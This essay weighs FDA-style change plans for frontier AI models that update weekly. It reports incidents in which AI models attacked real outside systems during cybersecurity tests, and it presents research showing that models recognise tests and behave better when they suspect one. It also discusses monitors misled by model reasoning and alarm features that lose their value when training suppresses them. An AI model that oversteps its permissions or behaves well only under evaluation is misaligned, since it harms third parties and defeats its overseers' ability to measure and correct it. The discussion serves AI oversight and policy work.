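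Anthropic had to revise its account of a model's aims. On July 30, it disclosed three similar incidents from other cybersecurity tests and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had found that Mythos 5 was much more likely to interpret the evidence from one incident as coming from a real system when they showed it the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context.

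Another model in those incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company, apparently for a different reason. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of these cases. Even so, an inspector who knew only that both models had broken into outside systems could not have told which model would stop if given a clearer instruction.

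A device produces only answers, so scoring them is enough. A general model can also act in the situations it is asked about. Mythos 5 might well have passed an acceptance test that consisted of direct questions about attacking strangers.

### When a model recognizes the test

UK AISI then checked whether the incident was isolated. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of this, they also recorded the main reason stated in its reasoning.

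| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
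| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, so an acceptance test would treat them alike. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra had a higher rate than both earlier OpenAI models in the table.

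The zero for Opus 5.5 is also uncertain because the model may have recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. Anthropic's newer models suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models have become safer or better at recognizing this kind of test.

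A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves at a rate u when it doesn't. If it recognizes a share a of the tests,

measured rate = (1 − a) × u.

If u is 5% and an update raises a from 10% to 90% without changing anything else, the measured rate falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. The developer would see a ninefold improvement, but users would still see a rate of about 5% in ordinary use.

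Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, partly because models sometimes make the same claim outside tests. They cite an OpenAI report that gives a rate of 0.76% for one model in internal use.

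In 2025, models could distinguish many tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from evaluations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. Such a result is more reassuring if the evaluators also report how often the models suspected they were being tested.

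Some evidence suggests that the improvement in newer models is partly real. Anthropic found that biased reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 showed has generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it on a separate test. Later learning can therefore repair a disposition as well as damage it. But in Anthropic's recreation of such incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% for malicious deliveries in UK AISI's test. The two tests had different designs and counted different actions, and neither test's results alone are enough to infer a model's general disposition.

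### What this does to a change plan

Under the draft plan for a general assistant, the developer could cut confirmation questions as long as the assistant still asked before sending, deleting or paying for anything. Suppose a weekly update passes the test on simulated office tasks. The updated assistant may ask only in tasks that look like the simulated ones, or only when it suspects a test. It may also explain the rule correctly to testers, then ignore it several hours into a difficult job. All of these versions would pass the test and so meet the plan's limit.

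Comparing the update with the original version doesn't solve this. If the original passes the test because it protects users' property and the update passes because it recognizes the test, the comparison shows no difference. A device maker, by contrast, can assume that any unintended effect of a change will show up in the device's output during the study.

A developer could still write a better plan. It knows what data went into an update, so it could write test prompts that resemble those data. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with such prompts that standard questions missed. The developer could also test the model's behavior in long tasks as well as its answers to questions. It could record how often each version treats a prompt as a possible test, and refuse to count a lower failure rate as an improvement if this has become much more common.

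These additions mostly cover failures that someone has already seen. Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one, but it says that building alignment tests that reflect how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

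### The comparison with drugs

One reply is that medicine often manages without this kind of understanding. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970 because patients in trials got better, though researchers still debate how it works. By the same reasoning, a regulator could judge an AI model by its results and leave the study of its goals to researchers.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a regulator must understand a product's mechanism before approving it. It is a weaker defense of the test results, because a patient's body does not try to pass the trial, as an AI system might. Patients' expectations can affect how they feel, so trials conceal who is receiving the drug. The equivalent for AI would be to conceal from the model that it is being tested, which seems to be getting harder with newer models. Evidence about lithium also accumulates because the substance stays the same,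 whereas an assistant that changes every week needs new evidence after each change.

### Inspecting the model's internals

Another reply is that developers could examine the model itself, not just its behavior. Marks and colleagues describe the best-known trial of this idea in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the software that scores AI answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included analyzing internal features and searching the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

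This is encouraging, and it suggests that an outside reviewer needs more access than an ordinary customer has. But the teams had a single model to study and knew they were looking for something. A regulator examining a weekly update would not know whether there was anything to find.

The results of Wang and colleagues are more directly useful for updates. The "bad character" feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though their behavioral test still showed no misalignment. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored 0% on the main test. A developer could check this feature after every update with a few dozen prompts, far less work than a full acceptance test.

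Wang and colleagues caution that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew which misbehavior to look for and compared a model before and after a short round of training. Longer training may change a model's internals so much that the original features no longer describe them well. An assistant that had learned for a year would then be hard to compare with the version that evaluators first examined.

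The changes are also hard to interpret. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* examines the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most after training on bad data, and finds that most appear to concern things unrelated to alignment, such as the layout of a prompt. In the Mythos 5 incident, the conduct was plainly bad, but Anthropic's examination of the model's internals only weakly suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

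A feature may also stop working as an alarm if the developer trains the model to keep its activation low. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which a model trained this way came to represent the same trait differently, although a stricter method held up through a second round of training. The developer should therefore keep its alarm features out of training, as it would sealed test questions.

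For now, inspecting a model's internals is more useful for stopping an update than for approving one. A sharp rise in a known bad feature, or a fall in the features behind refusals, is a good reason to hold an update back and test it further. Even if those features stay the same, the update may have changed something nobody knows how to measure.

### Limiting harm without knowing goals

It may also be possible to limit what a model can do, regardless of its goals. Both organizations involved in the UK incident partly agree with this approach. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is essential for a test environment to prevent harm even if a model attempts it, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

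Filters and monitors can help too, if they evaluate a model's actions rather than its explanations. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the company's three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

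This approach makes a general assistant less useful, because its usefulness comes largely from being able to reach email, files and websites. The developer can cut a research job off from outside systems completely, but an assistant that can send messages can send harmful ones. The developer also has to update the limits as the model's abilities grow. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 sometimes failed to carry out an attack only because it could not open the email or software accounts it needed. A later version that could open them might continue the attack.

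A model can behave better on average and still be more dangerous if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned model to date, but also as probably posing the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

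A change plan could use this approach by listing the assistant's permissions along with its training. The plan might let the developer retrain the assistant every week while the accounts it can use, the money it can spend and the files it can delete stay the same. Any increase in those permissions, or in a dangerous ability that makes them easier to abuse, would need a separate review. The developer would still not know which goals the assistant tended to pursue, but being wrong about them would do less damage.

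## Who reviews changes and what makes developers comply

A developer's promise to hold certain updates for separate review is worth little unless someone can carry out the review and stop the developer from releasing the updates without it. The FDA can do both for medical devices. But in the United States and the European Union, developers of frontier models do not need any authority's approval before releasing an update.

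### Why a change plan binds a device maker

A change plan helps define what a device maker may lawfully sell. If the maker of the intensive care monitor retrains its model, finds that the new version misses too many unstable patients, and releases it anyway, it is selling a significantly changed device that the FDA never authorized. US law classes such a device as "adulterated" or "misbranded", depending on its route to market, and forbids the maker to ship it. The FDA can send a warning letter, and the government can ask a court to seize the monitors or order the company to stop selling them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, lists fines and criminal prosecution among the agency's other powers.

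An inspection could reveal the violation, because the maker has to record failed tests in its quality system. Inspectors can examine those records and, in some cases, internal emails. A company that falsified the results would risk prosecution as well as losing its product.

Companies also have a reason to comply long before a case reaches court. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug company usually earns more from its newest products than from its older ones. Its future profits depend on approvals it does not yet have, so it wants the agency to think well of it. The paper defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. The tests supply most of the evidence for the regulator's decision, and the veto stops a company from ignoring a bad result.

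A frontier developer that breaks its own rules faces much milder consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the developer could still legally offer the model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a workshop of experts on drugs and AI, notes that large technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

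### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Proposals for an AI regulator modeled on the FDA go back to at least 2017. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Most of these proposals concern the release of a new model. A model that changes every week, or every few hours, is a harder case for both supporters and critics.

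#### Making companies produce evidence

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but argues that the FDA's power comes from its control over market entry. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Without this rule, the public would have to show that the product was harmful after people had taken it. The rule led companies to study drugs they had previously sold without knowing much about how they worked. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose their own tests and decide what to publish about them.

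Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for its own decision, so the company does more testing than it otherwise would. Most of the cost comes from the tests, not the agency's final decision.

This is a good argument for reviewing a model before its first release. But the AI Now Institute also finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market, and a continually learning model changes mostly after that point. Reviewing every update would restore the incentive to produce evidence, but the reviews would be too slow. During a 90-day review, a developer on a weekly schedule would produce about 13 versions, and one on Cursor's five-hour schedule would produce 432. A regulator can therefore govern such a model by controlling market entry only if permission to stay on the market depends on how the developer handles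 later changes. A change plan creates that condition for a device.

#### Approving the model or the product

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best for a finished application, because reviewers know what it is for. It doubts that anyone could list the possible harms of a general model in advance, and suggests that the methods financial regulators use for system-wide risks may suit such models better. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to require approval for the general model itself, because a fault in it can spread to every product built on it. It would also require a second approval for high-risk applications.

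The second position deals better with dangerous capabilities, which a review of one narrow product would miss. The evidence for it is fairly limited, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts and acknowledges that many of them may strongly support the FDA's approach.

It also proposes something close to a change plan. Developers would document the modifications they planned or could foresee, and share the list with others in the supply chain. A substantial modification outside the list would trigger further checks, such as an outside audit. But the proposal sets no pass marks for the planned changes, so a developer could list "weekly retraining on user feedback" and never trigger an audit, however much the model changed. Companies may also understate a change to avoid the costs it brings. The Ada Lovelace Institute says aviation companies have underreported changes to avoid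 the expense of retraining pilots, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX.

#### Finding a stable product to regulate

According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation works for drugs and devices because the regulator can identify the product and the company behind it. The regulator also knows roughly what might go wrong, can see that the company is running tests, and would probably notice if someone sold an unapproved product. They find that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, partly because so many people can modify a model after its release that it is hard to say when it has become a new one.

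Frequent updates make several of these problems worse. Regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of hip implant patients because those patients have the same implant. If a chatbot has had 52 versions in a year, a report about one version may be of little use in judging the next. Updates are also harder to observe than new models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the companies supplying computing power could help regulators detect large training runs. A small weekly update uses far less computing power, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the developer to report it.

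They think measuring risk may be the most serious obstacle. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, how to measure it and roughly how often to expect it. Nobody has comparable statistics for the worst harms a frontier model might cause, some of which have never happened. Even a very fast review would not solve this, because the reviewer would still not know which results were good enough.

One of their arguments is stronger for models that change often. If a company behaves well because it needs the regulator's next approval, a regulator that could veto updates would have constant leverage over a developer that releases one every week. If the regulator could veto only major launches, it would have that leverage a few times a year.

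Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The first general US drug law, in 1906, let the government act against drugs only after they were on sale. Congress required review before sale in 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. They suggest that lighter rules on registration and reporting could similarly teach AI regulators what to measure. For a model that changes weekly, a regulator might start by requiring a record of every version and its test results, then learn which kinds of update tend to cause trouble. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the risk that the first disaster could be hard to recover from.

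#### Cost and competition

Opponents of licensing, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson (quoted by the AI Now Institute), warn that it would lead to technological stagnation. Supporters also worry about the cost. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favors large companies and can keep prices high. Yet Carpenter and Ezell think approval may be easier to enforce when an industry has only a few large companies, because the regulator can keep track of them. A rule that drove out small developers could therefore make enforcement easier while reducing competition.

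Frequent updates add to the cost. A safety test with 31,000 fresh requests costs about the same for a developer with ten thousand users as for one with a billion, and both would have to repeat it for every release. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users, along with practical help. It says an office for small companies at the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, helped raise the approval rate for their applications from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. Such help would be useful, but it would not make the tests smaller, and a small developer could save more by releasing less often.

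#### Whether AI belongs with medical devices at all

Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the FDA was wrong to class AI as a medical device. An engineer can work out what a catheter or a program will do by inspecting its design or code. But a trained model's design reveals very little about its behavior, because the same type of network can recognize speech or classify images, depending on its training. Kim therefore thinks medical AI is more like drugs, whose effects researchers usually have to discover by trial.

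He objects that a change plan describing how a maker will retrain its model doesn't determine what the retrained model will be like. When developers update a medical model, they often replace one or more of its layers with random numbers and train it again. In one experiment he describes, researchers did this several times to only the final layer of a language model called BERT, and accuracy varied by tens of percentage points across the runs.

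The FDA's plans partly answer Kim's objection, because the maker has to test each retrained version and withhold any that fails. A bad random start would then matter only if it damaged something the test did not measure. That is much more likely in a general assistant than in a device with one job, so the objection is stronger for general AI.

Kim considers three remedies. Congress could amend the device rules so that an AI device had to match its predecessor on recent data from outside its training set. The FDA could open a new center for AI, which he thinks would suit the technology best in the long run. Or the FDA could regulate medical AI as drugs, in which case he says the proper way to ensure safety is arguably for developers to file a new application to begin trials for each new version of a model. That might be reasonable for a program that changes once a year, but not for an assistant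 that changes every week.

### The FDA's own limits

An AI agency modeled on the FDA might also inherit the FDA's weaknesses, most relevantly its reliance on comparing new products with earlier ones. Kim traces the history of WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its chain of predecessors goes back through products with no AI to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end. Section 515C guards against this kind of gradual drift only for changes made under a plan.

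Public evidence about the devices is often thin. Kim cites a study of AI device approvals in which over half of the validation studies did not report their sample size, and fewer than 2% of the approvals included a published scientific study. He also cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data not used to develop them. About half lost no more than five percentage points, but a few lost over 20. Kim goes too far in calling the 510(k) route a rubber stamp. The FDA can require performance data when it considers them necessary, and a company may submit tests that it never publishes, although hospitals can't rely on evidence they can't see.

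The FDA is also weaker at following up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. For devices, Kim cites a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. According to the report, the FDA had begun building a more active monitoring system but saw a significant gap between its projected needs and its funding. Large staff cuts followed in 2025.

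Even so, the FDA is far better equipped than most bodies that might oversee AI. It had about 18,000 employees in 2022 and a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies, had a budget of $430 million in 2023. Companies' fees pay for roughly half of the FDA's budget. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends similar fees for AI because they provide stable funding that does not depend on politicians. The AI Now Institute warns that they can give companies leverage, since the FDA regularly has to account to them for its budget. An AI regulator whose income depended on the number of updates it approved would have a financial reason to approve quickly, which a fixed annual fee would avoid.

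The FDA has tried reviewing the company instead of each product. Its precertification pilot selected nine companies that it judged excellent in areas such as quality and patient safety, and offered them a faster route to market for their software. Some senators objected that the agency was exceeding its legal authority, and the FDA conceded that point at the end of the pilot. For AI that changes hourly, this approach would let a regulator inspect a developer's testing process once instead of inspecting thousands of versions. The regulator would also need to check a sample of the updates, because an experienced developer can still release a flawed one. OpenAI had an established release process when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

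### Who can review frontier models now

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models already on the market. The AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive authority over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to a model's source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

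These powers apply to updated models as well as new ones. But the AI Office can act only after it learns of a problem, and the law lets it hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. That process might keep a dangerous model from staying on the market for months, but when a provider releases a new version every week, it is much too slow to stop one version before the next replaces it.

The United States has no federal law requiring approval of frontier models. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices, including those involving AI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC can investigate a bad update this way, but only after users have received it.

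The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). On December 3, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for updates, but the check's usefulness will depend on how demanding the standards are.

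Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the FDA's system because it would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

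Two companies have already given outside assessors internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

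| Reviewer or proposal | Does it cover changes after release? | Can it stop an update? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Not in advance; it can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| FTC | Yes, if a practice is unfair or deceptive | Not in advance; it can seek an order after investigating |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on the standards and the auditor's assignment | No legal power to do so |
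| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Depends on which updates the regulator evaluates | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Only if an update counts as a release that needs approval | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside the company could follow them | The government could block a model or limit capability growth |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, through its continuing access | No; it can report its concerns |
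| OpenAI's four assessors | Depends on each assessor's agreed scope | No; they can report their concerns |

The bodies with legal power over frontier models mostly act from outside and after the fact, while assessors inside the companies can see changes early but can't stop them. A resident assessor with access to the test results could tell whether weekly updates were gradually weakening a model's refusals, perhaps before any customer complained, but the company would decide what to do. Rost says voluntary company commitments are what actually govern the most capable models, and he finds their institutional design the weakest of the six arrangements he compares.

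These efforts to assess AI companies are small compared with bank supervision. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Those examiners work for the public, and regulators receive hundreds of standard figures from every bank each quarter. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and they have access through an agreement with the company they are assessing.

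### What a developer would gain from a plan

For a device maker, a change plan is worth the trouble only if it avoids enough separate applications. Write n for the number of significant changes a maker expects to make, a for the cost of each separate application, including sales lost while waiting, and b for the cost of preparing the plan and getting it authorized. The maker has to test each change either way, so the cost of testing cancels out. The plan saves money if

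n × a > b.

If a plan costs as much as three applications, a maker that expects two changes should skip the plan, while one that expects ten should probably write it. This may partly explain why so few AI devices have a plan.

A frontier developer does not have to apply for permission to update its model, so *a* is zero. The left side is then zero for any number of updates, and a plan only adds cost. A plan might also put the developer at a disadvantage, since it would have to withhold an update that missed a pass mark while its competitors could release theirs. The good publicity from a plan might be worth something, but a developer can get that from a safety framework it is free to revise.

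Developers' incentives would change if the law required approval for each update. With a 90-day review and one application at a time, a developer could release only about four updates a year. A company that wanted to update every week would have good reason to accept strict tests in exchange for a plan. It would also have a reason to press for vague limits or to describe a major change as a minor one. The regulator would need enough staff to refuse a bad plan, because otherwise the plan would legalize whatever the developer already did.

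Lawmakers could create a milder incentive without requiring approval for every update. They might impose a waiting period only on updates that increase a dangerous capability or give a model new permissions, and waive it for changes made under an authorized plan. The EU's code of practice already offers a small reward of this kind by giving a company fewer duties for a model that is similarly safe to one it has fully assessed. Liability could also help. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If courts or lawmakers treated compliance with an authorized plan as evidence of reasonable care, developers would have a financial reason to adopt one. Compliance should not protect developers completely, because a plan's tests can miss serious faults.

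Customers could act sooner than lawmakers. The AI Now Institute says that doctors and insurers strengthen the FDA's system by refusing to recommend or pay for products they don't trust. It also says that cloud services must obtain a security certification before holding US government data. A government department, bank or hospital could similarly refuse to buy an AI service unless the developer committed to a change plan, gave an outside assessor the test results and kept the previous version available. A large customer could enforce those terms through its contract, but they would protect people who use the same model through a free chatbot only if the developer applied the plan to every version it released.
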